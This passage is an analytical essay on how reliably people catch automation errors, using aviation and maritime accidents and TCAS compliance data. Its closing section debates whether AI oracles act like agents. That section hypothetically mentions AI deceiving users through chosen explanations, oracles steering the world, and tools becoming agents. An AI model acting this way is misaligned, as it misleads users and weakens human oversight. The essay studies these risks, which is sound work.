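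American Airlines had warned its pilots about this danger in a course that covered a 1992 accident near Kathmandu, in which a Thai Airways crew kept consulting the flight computer while flying towards high ground. The course advised pilots to turn to their charts if the computer was confusing them, and well over 95% of American's pilots had taken it. Aeronautica Civil concluded that such advice may not change what pilots do when they most need it. People in Skitka's simulator also obeyed many wrong directives, even after training about such errors.

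### Estimated positions on the *Royal Majesty*

Six months before the Cali accident, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) that the ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it was.

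The ship had left Bermuda for Boston at noon the day before. Its autopilot followed a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose, and within another 20 minutes the receiver had permanently lost the satellite signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimates did not account for wind and current, which pushed the ship west-southwest by an average of half a nautical mile an hour.

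The receiver signalled the change by chirping for one second and displaying "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", meaning that it had no satellite position. But its screen was small and in the chart room behind the bridge, and nobody had connected the receiver to an external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the manufacturer of the autopilot had not programmed it to recognise the mark. The main display therefore showed the ship exactly on its track.

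The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots always agreed with the display and could not reveal an error in it.

An alarm on the autopilot had the same weakness. It sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own estimate. Once the GPS receiver was also estimating its position, both calculations used the same compass and speed readings and gave almost the same answer. Johnson, Shea and Holloway, in *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents*, describe the ship's redundancy as little more than "skin deep". The barcode scan in the San Francisco overdose failed similarly, because it compared the tablets with an order that was itself wrong.

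The ship had an independent source of its position, Loran-C, a navigation system based on radio signals from land. Loran-C gave the correct position when the ship ran aground. Near Bermuda, the officers expected it to agree with GPS to within a mile. If the ship drifted steadily, the gap between the two positions would have reached two miles after four hours.

The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found them about a mile apart. They should have been about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB found no evidence of a fault in the Loran-C receiver and concluded that the officers were not deliberately comparing the systems. The chief officer may have been defending himself, or he may have honestly remembered a check he did not make, like the pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire.

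The NTSB says the error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours, although the times in its report give about 33 and a half. For most of that time the ship was on the open ocean, where the officers had no landmarks. At about 6.45 p.m. on the second evening, the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but he assumed it was the right buoy because the display showed the ship on course. It was probably a buoy marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes.

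The second officer took over at 8 p.m. His lookouts reported a yellow light at about 8.30, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. When the master asked whether he had seen the next buoy, he said yes, although he had not. He later said he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The ship ran aground at 10.25.

He had nearly two hours after the first light to call the master or steer the ship himself, and the authority to do either. The radar would have shown Nantucket if he had switched its range from six miles to twelve. A shallow-water alarm could also have warned him, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but the crew had left it at its harbour setting of zero. This crew had the best chance of the three to intervene effectively.

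Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* criticises the NTSB for concentrating on automation and almost ignoring basic seamanship. This is partly unfair, because the NTSB's probable cause statement also cites the second officer's failure to respond to signs that the ship was off course. But it is a useful reminder that an officer should investigate unexpected lights near a coast, whatever equipment is on the bridge.

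A similar fault nearly caused another grounding in May 2022. Marine Link's *Pilotage Concerns Raised After Near Grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024) summarises the official Australian report on the *Rosco Poplar*, a 225-metre cargo ship. One of its three GPS units began giving wrong positions, probably because of an antenna fault, and neither the crew nor the local pilot on board realised. The ship came within 200 metres of running aground. After the *Royal Majesty* accident, the NTSB had recommended that navigation systems compare several independent receivers and alert the crew to any discrepancy.

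### The idle engines of Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the approach had gone wrong several minutes earlier, when the crew let the Boeing 777 get too high.

To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that would take the aircraft to a preselected altitude. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to maintain a chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD. In HOLD, it leaves the power where the pilot has set it. The word HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit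 noticed it.

All three pilots later said they had believed the autothrottle would maintain the approach speed of 137 knots. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator on the case, explains why in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* (2014). If the speed on a 777 falls too low, the autothrottle normally switches itself back on, but it does not do so in HOLD mode. Boeing's manual did not make this exception clear, and the airline's training slides left it out. One instructor had experienced the problem and taught his students, including the pilot flying, about it, but the airline never added his warning to its manuals.

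The crew had plenty of evidence that the autothrottle was not controlling the speed. The thrust levers were at idle, the airspeed was falling, and lights beside the runway, which was in full view in clear weather, showed that the aircraft was too low. But at 500 feet the speed happened to be exactly 137 knots and the height was nearly right, so a quick look at either would have been reassuring. The aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700, and under the airline's rules the crew should have abandoned the landing at that point.

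The speed then kept falling. The instructor, who was monitoring the approach, pushed the throttles forward 28 seconds after the speed first dropped below 137 knots. The crew had realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. Cox thinks they would have landed safely if they had set normal approach power at 500 feet.

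Besides misplaced trust in the autothrottle, the NTSB blames fatigue, a heavy workload and poor supervision by the instructor. The pilot flying was still training on the 777. NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation by investigators, describes him as "stressed" about landing without the usual electronic guidance on the angle of descent. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew did not discuss such worries or their misunderstandings of the aircraft's systems.

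The airline's pilots also had little practice at flying by hand. The airline's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet above the ground. Pilots who rarely control the speed themselves have fewer chances to learn what the throttles should be doing during an approach.

### Why monitoring differs from taking advice

At Cali, the pilot asked the computer for one beacon, got another and sent the aircraft towards it without looking at the map. This was a commission error, because the dashed line on the map contradicted the selection. In the other two accidents, the crews mainly failed to monitor the equipment. They made omission errors when they took the lack of a noticeable alarm to mean that it was working as they expected. The second officer's response to the lights near Nantucket was closer to a commission error, because he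 kept to the displayed track despite evidence against it.

The Asiana autothrottle worked as designed, and the display correctly indicated HOLD. The pilots were wrong about what the autothrottle would do, so the case does not fit neatly into a calculation of how often crews catch wrong outputs.

Inattention also stops a driver from taking a wrong turn that a navigation device announces, but in a pilot it lets an autopilot's error continue.

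A ship's officer has to check the receiver repeatedly without the prompt that advice provides, and nearly always finds that all is well. People in experiments became worse at this kind of monitoring when the machine was consistently reliable and they had other work to do. The manufacturer of the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot warned in its manual that operators with little to do might fail to monitor the system.

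In principle, a slow failure gives people many chances to notice. If each look at an instrument has a probability q of revealing the fault, and the looks are independent, the probability of missing it n times in a row is

(1 − q)ⁿ

The *Royal Majesty*'s officers should have made about 33 hourly plots after the receiver lost its signal for good. If each plot had given them an independent 10% chance of noticing the letters "DR", the probability of missing the letters every time would have been only 3% (0.9³³). The chances were probably not independent, because the officers all used the same procedure of copying the coordinates from the screen, and anyone who did it out of habit could miss the letters on the 33rd plot as easily as on the first. More frequent checks of the same kind would have added little, but one comparison with the Loran-C could have revealed the error.

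People monitoring a machine also need to know what it should be doing. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam after its autothrottle reduced the engines to idle. Dekker (2023), in a report on the human factors in the accident, points out that the crew needed idle power at first because they had to slow down and descend at the same time. For 70 seconds the automation did exactly what they would have expected, although it was in the wrong mode. A pilot who checked the power setting during that time would have found nothing odd, and only the mode display could have revealed the fault.

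An alarm can make monitoring worse if people rely on it instead of checking for themselves. The NTSB calls this a primary/backup inversion, a term from the researchers Wiener and Curry. The letters on the GPS screen were supposed to be the main sign of trouble, with the autopilot's alarm as a backup, but the officers relied on the alarm alone. The NTSB saw the same pattern in a 1987 crash near Detroit, where the crew apparently trusted a warning system to detect a wrong take-off setting and did not check the flaps themselves.

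Monitoring a machine leaves less evidence than taking its advice. Hospital software records each alert that a doctor dismisses, but flight recorder data does not show whether a pilot looked at the mode display, so attentive and inattentive crews leave the same data until something goes wrong. The follow rate is close to 100% for both, because the automation carries out its own commands unless someone stops it.

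### How often crews notice

Aviation authorities have worried for years about pilots' dependence on automation. The UK Civil Aviation Authority reviewed incidents from 2002 and 2003 and warned that crews might accept whatever the aircraft was doing without monitoring it properly. A working paper for the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization proposed that the organisation assess how much pilots worldwide depend on automation.

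Massy-Beresford and Broderick, in *ICAO Study*, report that an ICAO-sponsored working group concluded that many pilots rely too much on automated systems and lack basic hand-flying skills, because training and guidance have not kept up with cockpit technology. According to their headline, this dependence is growing. Accidents and major incidents can reveal gaps in training, but a rise in their number would not by itself establish a trend in how pilots behave, which would require comparable measurements of ordinary flights from different years.

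AVweb's *Automation Erodes Pilot Skills* reports that a research team at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed a set of accidents and found that reliance on automation may have contributed to about 60% of them. Like the collection of drivers' accidents, the review leaves out problems that people corrected in time, so it does not show what share of problems people catch.

A report commissioned by the FAA and published in September 2013 found, according to Cox, that automated systems had contributed significantly to safety for many years, but that pilots sometimes relied on them too much and might be reluctant to intervene. It recommended that airline policies focus on managing the aircraft's flight path, for which the pilots are always responsible, rather than on using automation. The finding includes no rate, so it does not establish how often crews correct an automation problem.

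Reports of less serious incidents provide some evidence about how crews catch errors. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, analysed reports sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, an American database of incidents. Most of the errors were made by people, not machines, but all were detected before they could cause an accident. Few of the reports concerned slips, in which a pilot intends the right action but performs it wrongly. Alexander suggests that pilots usually correct slips themselves before they lead to anything worth reporting.

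Pilots found it harder to notice when they had decided on the wrong action or failed to take a necessary one, and air traffic control had to intervene in most of these cases. The selection at Cali was a wrong decision of this kind, because the pilot typed the letter he intended but wrongly believed it stood for Rozo. Controllers with radar might have seen the aircraft turn the wrong way, but those at Cali had no radar.

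Incident reports also cannot show what share of problems crews catch, because they leave out many that crews correct immediately. An observer in the cockpit during ordinary flights could count both corrected and missed problems, although crews might monitor the automation more carefully with someone watching.

In the 48 hours before the Turkish Airlines crash, the aircraft's autothrottle had gone into the same wrong mode on two other flights, according to Business & Commercial Aviation's *The Human Engine Interface* (2020). Both crews noticed the mode display and the falling speed, disconnected the autothrottle and landed safely. Crews therefore caught the fault on two of the three flights. Three flights are too few for a general estimate, and the two successes might have attracted little attention if the third flight had not crashed. The successes show that a crew could recognise the fault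 from the instruments in time. On the third flight, the captain was busy training a new first officer.

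## Collision warnings that pilots are told to obey and often do not

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large airliners, tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft gets too close. Pilots must obey it even if a controller tells them something else, whereas the crews at Cali and near Nantucket were supposed to question their equipment. Radar recordings from Europe show that pilots flew only about half of TCAS instructions as required.

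### From detection to instruction

TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, which reply to radio signals, and estimates how soon each will reach its closest point. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, describe two stages of warning. A traffic alert prepares the pilots and helps them look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which concerns only vertical movement. A "climb" or "descend" advisory requires the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute, and "level off" requires the pilot to stop climbing or descending. A fourth type only warns the pilot not to climb or descend beyond a limit.

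The advisory typically comes within 25 seconds of a possible collision, according to OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff. TCAS times its advisories assuming that the pilot will react within five seconds. International rules require pilots to follow the advisories unless that would put the aircraft in greater danger, for example from high ground or a stall.

The rule exists partly because pilots have little time to weigh alternatives. Also, when both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A pilot who does something else can cancel out the other crew's manoeuvre. Controllers cannot see these instructions, so they may unknowingly contradict them.

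In July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to descend, but the aircraft's collision avoidance system (TCAS) signalled them to climb. They followed the controller. The crew of a Boeing 757 followed their own TCAS instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Airlines and regulators have since stressed that TCAS instructions take precedence over the controller's.

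Some pilots still follow a controller's instruction when it conflicts with a collision advisory. *TCAS RA Survey*, an article on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, describes a 2011 incident over Switzerland in which the crew of a business jet followed a controller's clearance to descend during a "climb" advisory. The jet passed an Airbus 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally, and neither crew saw the other aircraft.

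### Two ways of scoring the same flights

The most detailed evidence comes from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used twelve months of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They found 1,256 initial advisories, or about one for every 7,200 hours. They excluded 80 that lasted less than eight seconds, because pilots might not have had time to respond, and another 144 that only set limits on climbing or descending, because the radar messages did not include the limits. That left 1,032 they could score for compliance.

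FlightGlobal reported that in the first edition of the study, published in 2020, pilots had flown 38% of advisories correctly after eight seconds, had not followed nearly 24%, and had flown 33% in the opposite direction. Michalski and Drozdowski later removed duplicate encounters and corrected some calculations, which barely changed these figures, but adding a second scoring method changed them a great deal.

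Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory with the speed the advisory requires. About 65% of the advisories were instructions to level off, usually issued when an aircraft was climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude. If the aircraft was still climbing after eight seconds, Method A could class the response as "opposite" even if the pilot was already slowing the climb.

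Method B allows for the aircraft's motion when the advisory began. It gives the pilot five seconds to react and then assumes an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet a minute every second. It also allows an error of 300 feet a minute in the radar data. For an aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when told to level off, the highest acceptable rate of climb after eight seconds is

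2,100 − (3 × 483) + 300 ≈ 950 feet a minute

Method B counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction since the advisory began.

| Response after eight seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| As required | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| None | no separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

Method B's figures cover only 894 advisories, apparently because they leave out the shorter instructions to level off. This omission does not explain the gap between the methods, because a separate breakdown in the same study applies Method B to 1,029 advisories, and its totals give almost the same percentages.

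After twelve seconds, the two methods nearly agree, at 55% and 54%, because pilots have had time to react and complete the change. Among advisories that lasted long enough, opposite responses under Method A fall from 34% after eight seconds to 17% after twelve and 11% after sixteen. Most of those counted as opposite at eight seconds were evidently late responses. Michalski and Drozdowski also think Method A may count too many responses as opposite, so the claim that a third of crews flew the wrong way is probably mistaken.

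Even so, by the more generous method, pilots did not respond as required to 45% of advisories. They responded as required much less often when told to climb (30%) or descend (34%) than when told to level off (62–69%). Crews usually intend to level off anyway, while a climb or descent may take them away from their assigned altitude. Of 38 crews told to climb or descend while in level flight, only two responded as required and 24 did not respond at all.

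### American estimates

Londner and Moss analysed 80,955 encounters between 2008 and 2016, mostly around large American airports, and found that pilots responded to 56% of climb and descend advisories. An earlier American study, which they cite, estimated compliance at 41% for climb advisories and 59% for descend advisories.

These rates are higher than the European ones, but they use a looser definition of a response. Londner and Moss counted a response if the aircraft reached 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. If weak and excessive responses are also counted in the European data, Method B gives about 74% for climbs and 73% for descents. That definition is even looser than Londner and Moss's, because it includes pilots who slowed a descent without starting to climb. The figures therefore do not show whether American or European pilots comply more often.

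Londner and Moss also found that pilots responded less often during approaches to parallel runways, to 45% of advisories compared with 62% at other times. On parallel approaches, they responded to only 7% of advisories that would have reversed their vertical direction, nearly all of which were instructions to climb during a descent. Climbing would have meant abandoning the landing, often because of an aircraft the pilots could see on the neighbouring approach.

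American rules allow pilots to decline an advisory if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can keep a safe distance. Some of the pilots who ignored advisories were therefore acting within the rules.

### Refusal, delay and misunderstanding

The radar data show how the aircraft moved but not why, so researchers need other sources. *TCAS RA Survey* summarises a voluntary survey in which 3,800 pilots from 90 countries described their experiences over five years. Their answers imply that crews did not follow about 11% of advisories. In 45% of those cases, the pilots said they had seen the other aircraft or avoided it by eye. In 15%, the advisory ended before they could respond, and in 11% they were too close to the ground.

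The survey's 11% is close to the 10% of advisories that drew no response or an opposite one under Method B, though the match may be partly luck because the two studies covered different pilots. Pilots who responded weakly or late would probably say they had followed the advisory, which could explain why the survey rate is so much lower than the 45% from radar. For climb and descend advisories alone, the share with no response or an opposite one was 27%.

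Comparing the same flights at eight and twelve seconds helps to separate delay from refusal. Of 66 crews who were told to stop descending and had responded too weakly after eight seconds, 35 were responding as required four seconds later, so they were probably just slow. After eight seconds, 41 crews had not responded to an instruction to climb or descend that was still active at twelve seconds, and 36 of them had still done nothing by then. Some of those 36 may have refused, while others may have been startled or failed to notice the advisory.

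Some pilots misunderstand the instruction. In older versions of TCAS, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant to climb or descend more slowly, but OPSGROUP reports many cases in which crews did the opposite. European rules require the current version, which has clearer wording. Michalski and Drozdowski assumed that every aircraft in their study had it, so the old phrase should account for few of their cases.

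Measurement error accounts for some of the rest. The radar system updated every four seconds, while the shortest period the researchers scored was eight seconds, and its software estimated vertical speed imprecisely. Flight recorders would give better data, but researchers can rarely access them.

Some pilots refuse an advisory because they can see the other aircraft. This may not give them the independent information that a meaningful intervention requires, since they may be looking at the wrong aircraft and cannot easily judge its height or know what its crew will do next. The survey's analysts therefore do not accept visual contact as a valid reason. They consider at most about 38% of the refusals legitimate, mainly because the advisory was too short or the aircraft was near the ground.

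When one crew doesn't follow an advisory, the other crew can also be affected. In November 2011, a Finnair crew continued descending despite a "climb" advisory, and later reported that they had kept the other aircraft in sight. The other crew had obeyed their own advisory to descend, so TCAS had to change it to a climb.

### Advisories when there is no danger

Many advisories appear when the aircraft are already safely separated. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, examined 36,689 advisories from five American metropolitan areas. About two-thirds involved aircraft with 500 feet of vertical separation, which is normal when one is flying under visual flight rules. TCAS issues an advisory at that distance because its threshold is at least 600 feet. Another 7% involved aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart,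 where TCAS had no information that the crew intended to stop climbing or descending.

About three-quarters of the advisories may therefore have been unnecessary, although TCAS was working as designed. Doctors who dismiss medication alerts face a similar problem. But more than four in five of the unnecessary TCAS advisories required little or no change in the flight path, so they do not fully explain why pilots ignore instructions to climb or descend.

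Obeying an unnecessary advisory also usually causes little disruption. OPSGROUP puts the typical change in altitude at less than 500 feet. As with fire warnings, obeying can therefore be sensible even when the advisory is probably unnecessary. The case for obeying is weaker near the ground or on a parallel approach, where doing so is more disruptive.

### Distance between the aircraft

Michalski and Drozdowski also checked how far apart the aircraft were when they passed, using only close encounters with a single advisory. Under Method B, the average vertical distances were:

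| Response | After a "climb" advisory | After a "descend" advisory |
|---|---|---|
| As required | 625 feet (2 cases) | 393 feet (5 cases) |
| Too weak | no cases | 336 feet (3 cases) |
| None | 297 feet (17 cases) | 250 feet (9 cases) |
| Opposite | 129 feet (1 case) | 69 feet (1 case) |

Michalski and Drozdowski conclude that compliance increased the vertical distance between aircraft, as one would expect, but they acknowledge that they had too few cases for statistical significance. There was no clear pattern for instructions to level off, partly because the aircraft often passed each other long after the advisory.

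Londner and Moss found the same association between compliance and vertical distance in their much larger sample. In simulations of dangerous encounters, they also found that pilots were less likely than average to respond in the riskiest situations. An average compliance rate therefore overstates how much TCAS protects aircraft. It would have understated the protection if pilots had been more likely to ignore advisories when the aircraft were going to pass at a safe distance anyway.

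### Letting the autopilot respond

Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot follow the advisory. If the autopilot is off, the function displays guidance for the pilot to follow by hand. Airbus presents the function as a remedy for poor compliance, alongside another that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace.

When the autopilot flies the advisory, the pilot's surprise and slow reactions matter much less. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint notice from the international federations of air traffic controllers and pilots, tells crews with this function to keep the autopilot connected and monitor the manoeuvre closely. They can still intervene, but the autopilot will follow the advisory if they do nothing. This should raise the share of advisories followed, whether they are right or wrong. EUROCONTROL's figures combine aircraft with and without the function, so they do not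 show how much it helps.

The notice also advises pilots to climb or descend at no more than 1,500 feet a minute over the last 1,000 feet before levelling off. This prevents some unnecessary advisories without requiring anyone to judge whether an advisory is genuine.

### False collision warnings near Washington

On the morning of 1 March 2025, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received warnings about aircraft that did not exist. One crew, at about 1,200 feet, told controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to AirlineGeeks' *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts*. Van Cleave, in *False warnings for aircraft landing at Reagan National in D.C*, counted at least 12 crews who reported alerts over the radio. A letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), based on an FAA briefing, reports ten false resolution advisories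 and three abandoned landings. The count of 12 probably includes crews who received only traffic alerts.

The FAA traced the false advisories to a counter-drone system that the Secret Service had operated outside agreed radio limits. At a Senate hearing, Ted Cruz blamed tests by the Secret Service and the Navy, and the FAA's acting head confirmed this, FlightGlobal reported. The Secret Service denied testing counter-drone technology that day (FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*). In the House letter, members asked whether the system had been in use for a test or against a suspected drone. Use against a suspected drone could explain the disagreement.

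Shieff (2025) reports in *DC False Alerts* that all the crews correctly followed the avoidance procedures and that no aircraft came too close to another. Six of the incidents occurred within eleven minutes. A controller told one arriving crew that the warnings had been happening all morning and that nobody had seen anything except on TCAS. He asked the crew to report anything they saw, but did not tell them to ignore an advisory.

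Crews who obeyed these advisories count as having missed errors under the catch rate's definition, even though they followed the rules. The weather was good, and the controller's warning gave later crews further evidence that the alerts were false. But a real aircraft could still have been nearby, and a collision near the same airport had killed 67 people a month before. Caution led to three abandoned landings, a modest disruption, although sudden manoeuvres in busy airspace also carry risks.

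### False terrain warnings

Interference with satellite navigation has made false warnings routine on some routes. An airliner's terrain warning system compares its satellite position with a stored map of the ground. Military units broadcast fake satellite signals to confuse drones, and these signals can give an airliner the wrong position, which may trigger a "pull up" warning when there is no high ground nearby. In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, a 2026 report for CNN, Hunt gives an estimate of about 900 flights a day affected by satellite interference. This includes all kinds of interference, so the number of flights with false terrain warnings must be lower.

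A pilot who is warned to pull up must normally climb immediately. According to a 2024 FAA presentation, a pilot who gets a false warning can either ignore it or carry out the mandatory manoeuvre. The pilot cannot mute the sound. The minutes of a related forum, FAA's *GPS Interference*, note that pilots learn to trust their instruments but must now judge how to respond to a false alarm.

Pilots sometimes have good reason to reject the warning. At 35,000 feet, an aircraft is higher than any mountain, and the crew can confirm the altitude from instruments that do not depend on satellites, so ignoring the warning there is an informed decision to override the system. Close to the ground at night or in cloud, the same warning could be genuine, and the crew may have no quick way to tell. A false position can also prevent a warning when there really is high ground ahead.

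IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), guidance from the international pilots' federation, does not tell crews to ignore terrain warnings in general. It advises them to

- discuss possible false or missing warnings before the flight;
- use navigation equipment that does not depend on satellites as much as they can;
- check for terrain and obstacles by eye if they continue an approach in clear weather after a navigation alert;
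- report suspected interference to controllers and record it for engineers, who can reset the equipment on the ground.

The reset matters because false warnings can continue after the aircraft leaves the affected area, and even on its next flight.

American and European regulators have given similar advice. In March 2026, the FAA added false terrain warnings to the signs of interference listed in its guide and told pilots to report interference immediately, according to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency revised its own bulletin in July, adding standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use during interference (EASA, 2026).

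IFALPA warns that a pilot who has received a false warning may be tempted to disregard a real one later. Its president, Ron Hay, told CNN that the warnings were becoming normal for some pilots. One airline pilot said that crews sometimes use a switch to silence them. This stops the distraction, but the crew may not get a genuine warning if they forget to turn the system back on.

Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, wants manufacturers to change the equipment instead. Better software could reject sudden jumps in position and stop the warning system from keeping false data after the interference ends. This would reduce false warnings without teaching pilots to ignore them.

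## The argument from these cases to AI systems that only answer

Holden Karnofsky's 2012 review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, used Google Maps as an example of how a very intelligent AI could be safe. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the institute was a charity concerned with the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. He thought it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

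### Google Maps as a safe tool

Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, which the user can take, change or ignore. Karnofsky says that tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely results and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out. Programmers can usually keep the calculation separate from the execution, so he expected they could build even a very powerful AI as a tool.

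He distinguished such a tool from the oracles in the institute's writings, which he took to be agents with goals of their own that people had confined to answering questions. Such an agent might have a reason to deceive its users. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no motive to trick anyone. Both only answer questions, so both are oracles in the broader sense.

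Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year that explaining a plan is harder than it sounds. The program has to choose among many possible explanations, so it needs a way to score them. If it aims for the best outcome for the user, a false explanation may score highest. If it aims for accurate predictions, it may give a patient a hopeless forecast that comes true because the patient gives up. Yudkowsky also doubted that users could judge the plans. If an AI recommended a DNA sequence because the resulting protein would cure cancer, people could not work out for themselves whether the protein would fold as predicted.

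He had also tried to define what people gain when a human has to approve a machine's suggestions, but had made little progress in stating it precisely. For ordinary errors, the catch rate provides part of the answer. If a share 1 − p of outputs is wrong and people act on a share b of those, wrong actions occur at a rate of

(1 − p) · b

instead of 1 − p. The students in Skitka's flight simulator obeyed 65% of wrong directives, so having a person carry out the directives prevented only about a third of the wrong actions that the aid would have taken on its own.

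### Why tools may become agents

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be a tool by default, because nearly all software was. Yudkowsky answered that most software acts without asking anyone. For example, a car's computer adjusts the fuel mixture without suggesting the change to the driver.

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that companies and armies will prefer agents because people are slow. If people account for a share t of the time a process takes, a faster machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/t. If a trading firm's staff cause half the delay in each decision, faster machines can at most double its speed while the staff remain involved. People may also start to do more harm than good. In chess contests between teams that combined humans and computers, the human players once contributed a great deal by choosing among the computer's suggestions.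 From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern adds that agents learn better because they can choose what data to collect and what to try next. An agent can also behave like a tool whenever acting would not help, so in principle it can do at least as well. This is a good argument about capability, but it doesn't show that agents are as safe as tools.

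*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could become an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan within their resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool becomes an agent only if its owner accepts the plan, which makes people's readiness to follow advice more important. AI companies are also trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

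Gwern questions whether even Google Maps is only a tool, because drivers act on its routes and become its "appendages", traffic changes, and Google receives data on the change and can adjust the app to increase its use. Google's later experiment in ten American cities worked somewhat like this, and is evidence that the app's advice can steer traffic. It does not show that the app has aims of its own, because people at Google had decided what the experiment was for.

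### An AI scientist without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" designed to have no goals. They describe three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers that worry them most, so removing any one would prevent most of the ways people could lose control of it.

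The Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals and very few ways to act on the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. Another would take a question and a possible answer and estimate the probability that the answer is right. In theory, each question would have one correct probability, so the system would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the world. It would also keep no memory from one question to the next. In practice, a trained network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues treat the resulting errors as a problem for further research.

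They accept that an oracle affects the world through its users and may therefore be viewed as an agent. This would be dangerous if the oracle had goals. For instance, an oracle that tried to be as accurate as possible over the long term might try to make the world more predictable.

Even an oracle without goals could give a forecast that makes itself true. Suppose a bank will fail if more than 30% of its depositors withdraw their money. If 5% withdraw after a forecast that it will survive and 50% withdraw after a forecast that it will fail, whichever forecast the oracle gives will be correct, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other. If only 20% withdraw after a forecast of failure, the bank survives either way, so the oracle can decide the bank's fate only if enough people act on its forecasts.

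Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer. A second copy of the AI could then estimate whether releasing the answer would cause harm, and block it if so. They also warn that a user could turn the system into an agent, even by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and having other software carry out the answers. A person who carries out every answer by hand has much the same effect, but more slowly.

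### The argument in steps

The case for treating an oracle as an agent can be set out in four steps:

1. An oracle's answers change the world when people act on them.
2. People act on some share of the wrong answers.
3. In those cases, the person has not served as an independent check.
4. The result is therefore the same as if the machine had acted by itself.

Comparing people who have a machine with people who don't can show that its answers change what people do, and experiments with planted errors can show how often people act on wrong answers. The rate at which people follow a machine's answers usually doesn't show either of these by itself.

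The argument does not depend on whether the person was to blame. The man who drove for ten kilometres along a railway line could have noticed his mistake, while Philip Paxson probably could not have seen the missing bridge in time. Because neither man stopped the error, they were not safeguards against it.

An oracle resembles an agent only to the extent that people act on its answers. If they catch half of its errors, the resemblance holds only for the other half. The resemblance is in the effects and doesn't imply that the oracle has goals. A road sign that someone has turned round has no goals, but it will send nearly every stranger the wrong way. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, people who follow an oracle give it affordances but not goals. If Bengio and colleagues are right that the worst dangers require goals, an oracle without goals would be much safer than an agent with them, even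 if people followed every answer, though its mistakes could still do a lot of harm.

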